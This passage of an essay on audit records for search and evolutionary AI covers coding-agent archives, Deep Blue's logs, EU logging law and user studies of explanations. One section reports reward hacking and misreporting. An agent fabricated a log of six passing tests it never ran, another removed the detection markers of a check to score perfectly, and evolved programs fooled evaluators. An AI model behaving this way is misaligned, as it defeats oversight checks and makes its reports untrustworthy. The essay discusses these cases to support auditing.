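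The generated paper offers physical reasons for these factors, for example that qubits near the boundary behave differently. The search used no knowledge of physics and kept the factors because they scored well. Zhao and colleagues themselves call the writing stage "post-hoc rationalization". The reasons may be correct, but nobody can confirm them by reading the archive.

The generated paper also seems to get the history wrong. It says the constants came from varying each one on a validation set, while Zhao and colleagues say the evolutionary search produced them. With a saved lineage, a reader can check such an account against the recorded changes.

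### An archive of agents that edit themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used an archive to evolve coding agents. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read, run and edit code. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, stayed fixed, and the search changed the agent's tools and working methods. The archive starts with one simple agent, and each iteration adds at most one more:

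1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but any agent with a score below 100% has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a feature to add and edits its own code to add it.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents get another 140.
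4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

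The first agent solved 20.0% of the test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so the edits that produced them would have looked like mistakes from the scores alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter rules for choosing parents. A version that always branched from the highest-scoring agent reached 39.7%, and a version that kept only its latest working agent reached 23.0%. They repeated the full system's run only on a different benchmark, so chance may explain part of these differences.

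Many of the edits are easy to understand. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Agent 24 replaced this with a command that swaps one exact piece of text for another, and fails if the text is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents descend from Agent 24. Agent 6 had a more complicated solution to the same problem, with edits by line number and a check that blocks changes that are too large. Zhang and colleagues say that different versions of the same feature can perform very differently. A reader can compare the code to see exactly how the two solutions differ, but not which difference mattered.

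### What happens to the failures

Zhang and colleagues describe their archive as a "complete, auditable lineage" of code changes and evaluations. But only 41 of the 80 agents (51.3%) in the SWE-bench run could still edit code, and the system discarded the other 39. The archive contains every ancestor of each surviving agent, but readers can't learn from it which kinds of edit tend to break an agent.

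The discarded agents' records probably survive elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues promised to release the full agent logs, and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code repository links to a folder described as containing all the language model output from the paper's experiments. This should include the discarded agents' output, although the repository doesn't mention it separately. An investigator would have to match these logs to the lineage to reconstruct the whole run.

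### A perfect score and a false log

In one case, the agent's language model wrote a false test log. It produced text that looked like a command to run some tests, followed by results in which all six passed, but it had never run them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a page by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains that the agent later read the log and concluded that its changes worked.

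Text that a model writes about its own work is therefore weak evidence of what it did. The software that runs the tests should write the log to a location the model can't edit. Otherwise, the archive would preserve a false log just as it would a real one.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to evolve agents that didn't invent tool results, using a new score that rewarded agents for stopping. They ran the system for 150 iterations. One agent earned a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage, but it had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without tampering. Choosing the final agent by score alone would have meant choosing the one that removed the markers.

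Sakana AI says the researchers caught this because they could trace every change. The claim is credible, since comparing the two versions plainly shows the edit that removed the markers. But someone still has to compare them. A perfect score after two edits is suspicious, and two edits are quick to read. Tampering that raised the score only slightly, in a run with thousands of programs, would be much easier to miss.

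In a code comment, the agent gave a harmless reason for the edit, saying it would record tool use in a structured format. The archive preserves both the edit and the comment, but it can't show whether the model meant to defeat the check or did so by accident while tidying up the code.

### What 121 runs contain

These examples come from a few lineages that researchers chose to write about. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 whole runs. The runs covered four evolutionary systems, five language models and 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Each run had 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 different programs. The records include the prompts and every program's text, score and parent.

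The winning lineages were short, typically six generations from the first program to the best one in mathematics and four in the contest tasks. Short lineages mean that anyone reading a program's history can skip most of the run, but also that the system used most of its budget on branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine kinds: bug fixes, external dependencies (such as using an outside software library), architectural changes, composition, local refinement, pruning, refactoring, efficiency and hyperparameter tuning. Hyperparameter tuning, which means adjusting numbers in a program, was the most common. Three other kinds were the most likely to raise the score:

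| Kind of edit | Number of edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External dependency | 104 | 3.58 |
| Efficiency | 464 | 1.61 |
| Architectural change | 1,075 | 1.55 |

An odds ratio of 3.58 means that the odds of a higher score are 3.58 times as large with this kind of edit as without it. If 20% of other edits raised the score, about 47% of edits of this kind would. The ratio measures how often a kind of edit helps but not how much it adds to the score.

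The labels are also uncertain. A language model assigned them, and Pelleriti and colleagues had people relabel 200 of the edits without seeing its answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of those 200. Agreement was poor only for external dependency, the category with the highest odds ratio. Two thirds of the edits also had more than one label, so an increase in score often can't be attributed to one kind of change.

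The researchers also looked for lines of code that the system had deleted and later put back. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines it added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In 118 of the 121 runs, this share grew as the run went on. A program can therefore change much less over a lineage than the number of edits suggests. Comparing it with a distant ancestor first can make it easier to understand, because edits that cancelled out don't appear in the comparison.

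### Tuning and overfitting

A lineage's score can rise without any new discovery if the numbers in its programs improve. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimization method to adjust only their numbers. With just 24 evaluations each, 22 of the programs improved. Tuning matched or beat the best score from the whole run for 13 of the 15 programs where they made that comparison. In one geometry run, evolution had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an earlier program reached 0.886. Much of the later progress in these mathematical runs may therefore have come from finding better numbers for ideas the programs already contained.

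Better scores can also fail to carry over to new tests. The programming contests have public tests, which the evolutionary systems used, and private tests, which determine the final ranking. When Pelleriti and colleagues scored the programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs suited the public tests better than the problem itself. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

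A lineage that stores only edits and public scores shows neither problem. An archive could also store each program's score on tests that were not used to choose parents. The point where the two scores begin to diverge would show which edits were fitting the program to the public tests.

### Testing why a change works

The lineage shows when a change entered a program and what it replaced. To find out whether the change caused the program's performance, researchers need an ablation, in which they remove one part and test the program again.

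Zhao and colleagues did this with another of their evolved algorithms, which trains neural networks to solve physics equations. It limits how large certain weights in the training objective can become and how quickly they can change, and it adds shortcuts between the network's layers. Removing any one of these three features made the results less accurate. This is good evidence that all three help, and much stronger evidence than a plausible account of why they should.

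The difference between a parent's score and its child's can substitute for an ablation and takes less compute, but it is noisy. If an agent solves 40% of 60 tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a child that scores 3 points more than its parent may have done so by chance.

A change can also depend on other changes. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents make several attempts at a task and use a language model to pick the best. If a researcher removed the picking step, the extra attempts would probably become useless too. The score would fall, but the picking step alone would not account for the whole difference. To separate the effects, the researcher would have to test the agent with both features, with each one alone and with neither.

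Even a successful ablation may not fully explain a result. If Ellenberg and colleagues had removed the digit-reversing step and seen the score collapse, they would have known the step mattered. They needed a proof to know why, and to be sure that it would work for untested sizes.

### Why the model proposed it

An archive can also store the prompt that led to an edit and any reason the language model gave. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the reason given in the proposal for finer-grained editing is that overwriting whole files risks losing unrelated code. That reason is sensible and may be the real one, but a neural network generated the proposal, and the archive doesn't contain the computation that produced it. Chen and colleagues' experiments with four-in-a-row showed that much of what a model writes before a choice can have almost no effect on that choice.

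Pelleriti and colleagues tested how far the prompt determines the result. They took 36 edits that had each produced a new best program and gave a language model each edit's prompt ten times. The new programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The stored prompt therefore doesn't explain why the model wrote one program and not another.

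Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain in score is "broadly reproducible", but the 76% doesn't establish this because it compares total scores rather than improvements over the parent. If the parent scored 0.90 and the new best program 1.00, a replay that scored 0.76 would be worse than the parent. A better measure would be the share of replays that beat the parent.

In newer systems such as *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the language models are persistent agents that design and run experiments as part of the search. These agents may carry out a whole investigation between a parent program and its child, and an archive that stores only the finished programs would leave that work out.

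### How mathematicians inspect a run

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied how people use these records. They gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the group created more than 2,300 experiments. The interface showed a chart of the best scores, a tree of the programs and a sortable table. Users could also open any program to see its code, the mathematical object it produced, pictures of that object and an AI-written summary.

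A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, some more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians mostly judged a run by looking at the score chart first, then at the objects and the pictures, rather than by reading the code. The summaries were vague, but they helped users decide which programs to examine more closely. Some users let a run continue, hoping simpler solutions would appear.

Bäuerle and colleagues list Ellenberg and colleagues' paper among the publications that resulted from this work. Ellenberg and colleagues did read the code, once a score had shown them that it was worth reading. Here, the archive's charts and pictures help people find a promising program among thousands, and the code helps them understand it.

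The mathematicians also had to watch for programs that exploited the scoring. One program defined a new kind of list with a different meaning of "length" to fool the evaluator. A user remarked that runs that seemed to be doing well were often cheating. An AI critic in the interface looked for loopholes before a run began, but new ones still appeared.

After finding a loophole, users changed the scoring and started again. They soon had dozens of similar experiments and struggled to remember the differences between them. One user asked for a tree of the changes. A program's history includes these human decisions. If a mathematician adds a penalty that rules out one approach, later runs may contain no programs that use it, and their archives won't show why. The record should therefore link each run to earlier versions of the prompt and the evaluator.

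The study drew on interviews, messages and usage logs, with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the tree or the summaries improved anyone's understanding. Most of its authors worked for the company that makes AlphaEvolve.

### The search and the finished program

How a program was developed and why it makes a particular decision are separate questions. For Zhao and colleagues' decoder, a user can easily answer the second from the finished rule, without seeing the archive. If a possible error is near the boundary and affects the stored result but isn't isolated, the rule multiplies its weight by 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8. The archive becomes useful when someone asks why the first factor is 1.5 rather than 1.4.

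The evolved coding agents are the opposite case. Their lineage explains why an agent has a command for replacing exact text, but the language model chooses which line to change with it. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same evolved agent with different language models, it solved 33.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The code and its history were identical in both tests, so they can't explain why the agent solved a task with one model and failed it with the other. An investigator would need a log of what the agent did on the task, and would still have to explain the language model's choices.

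## What the record leaves out

Search programs save time by leaving most of their options unexamined, so even a log of everything a program did has gaps. Programs also overwrite or discard results as they work, which creates more gaps. A log may be enough to check a choice but contain almost nothing about the alternative a person asks about.

### Bounds instead of values

Alpha-beta pruning, the standard shortcut for minimax, skips the rest of a branch once it can no longer change the choice. Suppose a program playing White has finished examining move A, which is worth 5. It turns to move B and finds that Black's first reply leads to a position worth 3. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so B can't be worth more than 3. Because A is worth 5, the program drops B without examining Black's other replies.

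The log now contains an exact value for A and only an upper limit for B. That is enough for some questions:

| Question | Answer from the log |
| --- | --- |
| Why A rather than B? | Black's first reply holds B to 3, and A is worth 5 |
| How much worse is B? | At least 2 points, possibly far more |
| What is Black's best reply to B? | Unknown, since the program examined only one |
| What if Black overlooks that reply? | Unknown, for the same reason |
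| Is B better than D, which the program dropped at "at most 4"? | Unknown, since either could be worth less than the other |

The log's contents also depend on the order of the search. Suppose Black has two more replies to B, worth 8 and −4. If the program had started with B, it would have examined all three replies and logged B's exact value, −4, but it would still have chosen A.

With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead for each side leads to 810,000 final positions. An alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first scores only 1,799 of them. Those scores are enough to prove the choice, but the log records nothing about the other 99.8% of positions.

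Move C in the Monte Carlo example is a worse gap than move B, because a single reply rules out B but three visits don't rule out C. MCTS leaves out moves that seemed unpromising but might have changed the choice, whereas the positions alpha-beta leaves out could not have changed it, given the program's scores. Simulations added later can't show what information the program had when it chose. Similarly, an archive can't show why agents failed if it has dropped them.

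### Overwritten and inherited results

Different orders of moves often lead to the same position. To avoid repeating work, chess programs keep a table of positions they have searched, typically with a score or bound, the depth of the search and the best move found. The table has a fixed size, so new entries overwrite old ones. When the search ends, the table may still hold the score that decided the move, but not the entries used to compute that score.

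Old table entries can also influence later results. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt describes an example from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue searched further along a line when one move stood out from its alternatives. Its table kept such a move labeled "singular" for a couple of extra plies (a ply is one move by one side), even if the move no longer qualified. A rerun starting with an empty table could therefore search different lines deeply.

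AlphaGo Zero keeps part of its tree after each move, which causes a similar problem. Suppose 40 of move A's 72 simulations went through the reply that the opponent then plays. The next search starts with those 40 and adds its own. An outsider who starts from an empty tree will get different counts and possibly a different move.

### Timing and chance

Large searches run on several processors at once, and small differences in timing can change the tree. In the Monte Carlo example, the 101st simulation goes to C. Suppose a second processor starts the 102nd before the first processor has finished. Many programs temporarily count an unfinished simulation as a loss, so that processors don't all search the same branch. This lowers C's selection score to about 0.51, so the 102nd simulation goes to B. If the first processor had finished slightly earlier and returned a value of 0.75, C's score would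 have been about 0.70, and the 102nd simulation would have gone to C.

Time limits have a similar effect, as they do in planning. In *Komodo 8*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2014) reprints IBM's log for Deep Blue's tenth move in the first game of the 1997 match. After five seconds, the program's top choice was pawn to e5. Within the next half minute it switched to pawn to h6, which it eventually played. On a much slower machine with the same time limit, it might have played e5.

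Some programs also use random numbers, for instance to vary their priors or to choose among moves in proportion to visits. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. If nobody saved the seed, a rerun will probably differ.

### Storing a search or repeating it

Saving everything is practical for a search that examines few positions. A Go network gives a prior to each of 362 possible moves, including passing. At four bytes per prior, each position takes about 1.4 kilobytes. The priors for a search of 500 simulations therefore take less than a megabyte, and those for a game with 100 moves by the program take about 72 megabytes.

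*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Deep Blue evaluated roughly 200 million positions per second and normally had three minutes per move, which makes 36 billion positions per move. At only 16 bytes each, these would have filled 576 gigabytes per move and about 23 terabytes over 40 moves. Ordinary hard disks held a few gigabytes at the time, so IBM could have kept only a summary.

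The alternative is to keep enough information to repeat the search exactly, which would regenerate the whole tree on demand. An operator would need to save:

- the position and the earlier moves of the game, which matter for draws by repetition
- the exact program, its settings and any network weights
- the contents of any table or tree that the search inherited
- the random seeds
- the number of positions or simulations at which the search stopped
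- the order in which parallel simulations started and returned their results, unless the program ran one at a time
- details of the hardware and numerical software, because rounding can differ between machines and tip a close choice

Most of this is small, and one copy of the program and its weights can serve for many decisions. But the operator also has to keep a machine that can run the program, unless the log already holds every network output.

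### The Deep Blue dispute

In the 1997 match between Kasparov and Deep Blue, a search record existed, but the people who wanted to check it couldn't see it. The Independent's chess column reported that in the second game everyone expected Deep Blue to move its queen to b6 and go after Kasparov's pawns. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then placed its bishop on e4, which shut down Kasparov's counterplay. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) quotes the grandmaster John Nunn as saying that most computers of the time would have taken the pawns without hesitation. Kasparov lost the game and later suggested that people might have been choosing moves for the machine.

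Kasparov asked for Deep Blue's logs. *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (Chandrasekaran, 1997) reports that IBM agreed on 10 May to place a copy with a neutral party. The next evening, after Deep Blue won the match, IBM said it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Later that month, Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he still didn't have the complete printouts. According to Silver, IBM published the logs in 2000 in both a raw and a more readable version.

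Schaeffer and Plaat had already offered a technical explanation in 1997. They report that Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move, and that its original choice, the queen move, had "failed low", meaning that its score fell below the range the search was using. That result gives only an upper limit on the score, like the 3 for move B. The program then had to look for a better move. Silver and The Independent place the choice between the queen move and the pawn exchange one turn before the bishop move, so Deep Blue may have spent the 15 minutes on that earlier decision.

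Tests with later programs suggest that a machine could have found these moves. Silver reports that three leading engines chose the pawn exchange, although the queen move would also have kept a strong advantage if Deep Blue had followed it with the same bishop move. Hyatt found the two options close and thought the choice depended mostly on the time limit. These tests make human help unnecessary as an explanation, but none of them reran Deep Blue itself.

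The logs can't fully settle the accusation either. In the comments below Silver's 2015 article, a reader quotes Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked on Deep Blue, as saying that the logs show each move as the machine's preferred line just before the machine played it. The reader objects that IBM could have added this before printing the logs. There is no evidence that it did, but IBM alone controlled the published record for three years and retired the machine without a public rerun.

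IBM could have prevented much of this argument by giving the arbiters a sealed copy of the log after each game. A modern operator could publish a hash of the log after every move. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it would no longer match if anyone edited the file later. It can't prove that the log was accurate when the program wrote it, so a convincing audit would also need to rerun the program.

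### Reading Deep Blue's logs

The logs are also incomplete as explanations. In the final position of the second game, Deep Blue moved a rook to a6, and Kasparov resigned. Analysts soon found that he could have moved his queen to e3, apparently forcing a draw, although a commenter on Silver's 2014 article argues from deeper computer analysis that the draw was not forced. The log entry contains a 1.62-pawn advantage for Deep Blue and a line in which the queens are exchanged, but not the queen move to e3. An exact minimax score requires examining every reply, so Deep Blue must have searched that move to some depth and underestimated it. Schaeffer and Plaat say the drawing line was too deep for the search, but a reader can't trace the mistake without the missing branch.

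Even the printed parts are easy to misread without a key written by someone who knows the program. Silver writes that Deep Blue "never even considered anything else" before advancing a pawn to f4 in the second game. The log below that sentence shows that, at a depth of ten, Deep Blue scored a bishop move to d1 higher, at 0.45 pawns to 0.41 for the pawn move. The pawn move regained the lead in the next round of search, 0.46 to 0.43, before time ran out. Silver and Hyatt also read the depth figures differently. Silver takes "11(6)" to mean eleven plies, while Hyatt, partly from memory, adds the two numbers and takes "9(6)" to mean fifteen.

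In the first game of its 1997 match against Kasparov, Deep Blue made a move that no search tree could explain. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, told the author Nate Silver that a bug had left it unable to select a move, so it chose one at random (*Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win*, 2012). Accounts usually identify this as its 44th move, rook to d1, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists as its last before it lost. According to Boyd (2015), Silver argues that Kasparov took the odd move as a sign of superior intelligence. An audit trail that recorded the error and the switch to random choice would have ruled out that interpretation.

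### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assign school places, to record events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The right to an explanation, set out in *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It lets people significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the rules that define high-risk systems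 were also postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

A search log could meet much of the logging duty if it also recorded errors and other events needed to spot risks and monitor the system. The Act doesn't require a record of every rejected option, so a compliant log might be useless for answering a contrastive question. The technical details are also unsettled. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was finished. A raw search log would almost certainly not satisfy the right to an explanation. The Act's introductory text, as reproduced by Springlex, says an explanation should be "clear and meaningful" and help people exercise their rights. A parent who asks why a child didn't get a place at school B learns little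 from "B is worth at most 3". The school authority would have to turn that score into reasons, and might need a new search if the old one had barely examined B.

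## Whether people understand decisions better with the record

Researchers have tested explanations of searches and plans on students, game players and other volunteers. Their experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people like an explanation, whether they can predict what the system will do, whether they can find its faults, and whether they get better at the task themselves. These outcomes don't always occur together. For example, a chess student may enjoy a program's commentary but learn nothing from it.

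The most direct evidence concerns faults, because one experiment showed people the same agent with and without its search tree.

### One agent, two trees

Dodge and colleagues used the Tug of War agent, which chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. They recruited 22 university students who had played real-time strategy games but had not studied AI, and randomly split them into two groups of 11. One group could browse a tree that included the enemy purchases and game situations the agent predicted. The other group saw the same tree cut off below the agent's own options, which left only its possible purchases and their estimated values. An agent that doesn't search could provide roughly the same information as the shortened tree. Both groups watched identical play, so differences in the agent's skill can't explain the results.

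The students worked through seven decisions from a game the agent won. Each time, they predicted its purchase, watched the replay, studied the explanation for two minutes and answered written questions about what had happened and why. The questions came from after-action review, a debriefing method that the US Army devised in the 1970s and the researchers adapted for judging AI. They then counted the statements that used the explanation to say something about the agent's reasoning:

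| Kind of statement | Cut tree | Full tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads off what the explanation shows | 7 | 23 |
| Infers something about how the agent works | 9 | 16 |
| Reports a flaw, or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the group's overview of its project, adds that 10 of the 11 people with the full tree made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 with the cut tree. In groups this small, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

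The design also favours the full tree, because people can't remark that the agent expected more enemy marines if their explanation contains no expectations about marines. The content of the flaw reports is better evidence. All four reports from the cut-tree group were disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as asking why it had left money unspent. Some people with the full tree also complained about strategy, but others identified specific predictions that had failed. One noticed that the agent had strengthened the bottom lane against an attack that then came from the top.

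It is unclear whether people with the full tree understood the agent correctly. Dodge and colleagues say their study reveals little about the accuracy of participants' ideas and is too small for meaningful statistical comparisons.

### What people missed

In screen recordings of 21 participants, ten (five in each group) only panned and zoomed, so they saw only the branches that the software displayed at the start. A saved tree may contain the answer to someone's question, but people who explore this little will miss it unless the opening view includes it.

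In *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (2020), Mai, Khanna and colleagues had earlier given 11 students a paper version of the tree that showed the agent's four best options. Seven liked its size, three wanted it larger and one wanted it smaller. At least one student also asked to see the purchase that the agent considered worst.

Several of these students read too much into the tree. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and another described a game plan in place from the beginning. The tree covered only two rounds of lookahead, so it could not have contained such a plan. The students had probably connected separate decisions into a story of their own.

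People in both studies also asked where the percentages in the tree came from. The percentages are network outputs, and the tree doesn't explain them. Experienced players were especially critical. One objected that the agent gave a baneling a higher value than a marine when "there's clearly a better answer".

The participants who complained about unspent money were asking about every purchase that would have used up the budget, but a node in the tree stands for only one purchase. To answer them, a program would have to find all such purchases and compare each with what the agent did. The database queries that Lam and colleagues developed for the same game could do the first step.

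Fifteen of the 22 students in the later study also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. Those with the full tree reported less mental demand than those with the cut tree (a median of 11 against 14.5) and less effort (13 against 15.5), but more frustration (9 against 3).

### Looking for ten known errors

A later experiment scored people's answers against a list of known errors. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had taken no classes in AI. They watched the Tug of War agent lose a game and examined its tree at two decisions. The trees contained ten errors, five from the model that predicts the next situation and five from the network that scores the leaves. All ten were based on errors the agent had made, but the researchers exaggerated some because people in pilot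 tests had rarely noticed them.

All 65 participants saw the same trees. Of these, 33 followed the review procedure, which required them to explain the agent's decisions, suggest changes and finish each row of the tree before starting another. The other 32 explored the trees freely.

| Average per person | Tree alone | Tree with review procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
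| Share of the ten errors found | 8% | 23% |
| Share of reports that matched a known error | 12% | 18% |

With the tree alone, people found less than one of the ten errors on average. This counts against the view that the tree is itself the explanation, especially since the researchers had made the task easier by cutting the display from 20 possible purchases to five while keeping every error in it.

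The review procedure roughly tripled the share of errors found. Khanna and colleagues write that it made people almost six times as likely to find a given error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates how much the probability rose. The procedure may have worked partly by making people look longer and more thoroughly, since the review group spent significantly more time on both decisions. The group still missed more than three quarters of the errors within its two-hour sessions.

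The low match rates in the last row are harder to interpret. The researchers told participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem." Some of the unmatched reports may therefore describe real weaknesses that weren't on the list.

Every group in the experiment had a tree, so the results measure the value of the procedure and not of the tree. Dodge and colleagues had earlier given both groups the same procedure and varied the tree. A study that varied both could show whether people with a good procedure still need the tree, or whether they could find as much by carefully reviewing the replay.

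### Judging a robot's route

Planning researchers have tested a related skill, telling the best plan from one that merely works. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), 27 people supervised a simulated robot in a search-and-rescue game. The robot proposed routes on 12 maps, but the player's map was out of date because rubble had changed the building. Players earned 50 points for judging a route correctly and lost 20 for a mistake. They could trade 5 points for an explanation, which consisted of corrections to their map.

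Players who bought explanations were right in the great majority of cases. Most players strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game.

Both results are weaker than they sound. No comparison group judged the same routes without explanations. The corrections also gave players the facts they needed to compare routes, so a high success rate is unsurprising. The researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that was impossible to follow, but the game contained no such routes, so the study never tested players' growing trust against a robot that made a serious mistake.

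When a route was already the best one on their own map, players didn't need an explanation, but they still paid for one about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to caution and to the mental effort of working out the best route.

In a companion study, 22 other people played the robot and explained its routes by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Those with no limit on length mostly marked every difference between the two maps. Those asked to be brief mostly chose the smallest set of corrections that made the route look best, as model reconciliation does. Many also added written comments, so people may want to say more than corrections can.

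### Learning to play

The clearest positive result comes from a study of curling, in which players slide stones across ice and try to finish closest to the centre of a target. *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions* (Silva, Bowling and Lelis, 2021) tested whether people could learn strategy from a single decision made by an algorithm related to MCTS. Most of the 122 participants had little or no experience of curling.

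After a tutorial, everyone saw a shot that the program had chosen, which placed a stone in the centre of the target behind another stone that shielded it. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups:

- 41 people saw only the shot and its estimated chance of winning, 63.56%.
- 41 people also saw slightly different shots and how much each would lower that chance. One comparison, for example, showed the cost of sliding past the line through the middle of the target.
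- 40 people saw the same number of comparisons, but the system had chosen them by a reversed rule that picked the features that revealed least about the chance of winning.

Everyone then judged pairs of shots in four new positions. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would earn about 1 point out of 4. People who had seen the good comparisons averaged 2.83, against 1.68 for those who had seen only the shot and 1.61 for those who had seen the poor comparisons. The three groups had done about equally well on an earlier quiz about the rules.

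Participants could also write down their reasons. In the group with good comparisons, 73% of these comments mentioned protecting a stone or hiding it behind another, compared with 38% in the group that saw only the shot and 25% in the group with poor comparisons. Extra information evidently helped only when it was about something that mattered.

Silva and colleagues tested a narrow lesson. They chose the training position because it showed the value of hiding a stone, and all four test positions offered a chance to use that idea. They did not test experienced curlers, strategies that depend on several features at once, or how much people remembered later.

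The comparisons also came from new simulated games, not from the saved search tree. After the program chose its shot, the system sampled 10,000 variations of it and used these games to estimate their value. This supports explaining a choice by testing alternatives, as planning researchers do. It is weaker evidence for keeping the original record, which may contain few of the variations a learner needs to see.

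### Predicting the next move

There is less evidence on prediction, and the main experiment used an agent that doesn't search. In that experiment, described in an overview by Dodge and colleagues, 124 people tried to predict 14 decisions by an agent that chose which of four areas to attack. Some people got no explanation. Others saw a map of the agent's attention, bars showing its expected reward by type, or both.

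The bars helped prediction more than the maps did, but success varied widely between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better accounts of how the agent worked than people who saw neither. Apparently, an explanation can help people describe an agent better without enabling them to predict its next move reliably.

The researchers suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no explicit model of its own world, so they built the Tug of War agent. They also asked participants to predict its purchases, but mainly to keep them engaged, and compared the groups on other measures. One student said that understanding the tree made the next move easier to predict. To test that, researchers would have to compare how many moves people predict correctly with and without the tree.

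### Liking an explanation, even a deceptive one

Ratings are easier to collect. Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023), in *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, surveyed 22 people, most of them experts in AI but new to SameGame, a puzzle in which players remove groups of coloured blocks. The respondents rated explanations of moves that MCTS had recommended or passed over. These are the average scores for usefulness, out of 5:

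| Part of the tree used | Search statistics | Features of the board | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The move alone | 2.05 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| The move and its alternatives | 2.77 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| The expected sequence of moves | 2.59 | 3.91 | 3.55 |

Respondents gave the worst score to the kind of explanation closest to the raw record. A typical example gives the move's best score and says the algorithm evaluated the move 3,307,849 times. The poor rating fits Lu and colleagues' premise that end users find raw tree statistics hard to interpret. Respondents preferred explanations that described the board, and those that drew on more of the tree than the move itself. With 22 respondents, the differences between the top few scores mean little. Each kind of explanation also came with a different board, which may have affected its rating.

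The survey also included a deceptive explanation that the researchers wrote by hand. It gave bad points as reasons for the recommended move and good points as reasons against the other one, so a careful reader should have seen that it made no sense. It still averaged 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness, and it scored higher on usefulness than four of the nine genuine explanations. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking it.

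A high rating is therefore poor evidence that people have understood a decision, yet many studies rely on ratings. An and colleagues had users compare the quality and user-friendliness of their shared-ride explanations with those from two other methods in five scenarios. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system liked explanations that compared its proposed manoeuvre with an alternative. One participant thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in encounters with several ships. The researchers warn that some of this enthusiasm may fade.

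*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations from agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Contrastive explanations made people trust the system more, feel more confident that it was correct and feel that they understood it better. In some scenarios, though, people given no explanation were more confident in the system than people given a full one. The paper treats this as a risk of explaining badly or at too much length. But lower confidence is a good result if the system is wrong. To measure misplaced trust, researchers need to mix sound decisions with faulty ones and test whether an explanation helps people accept the sound ones and reject the faulty ones.

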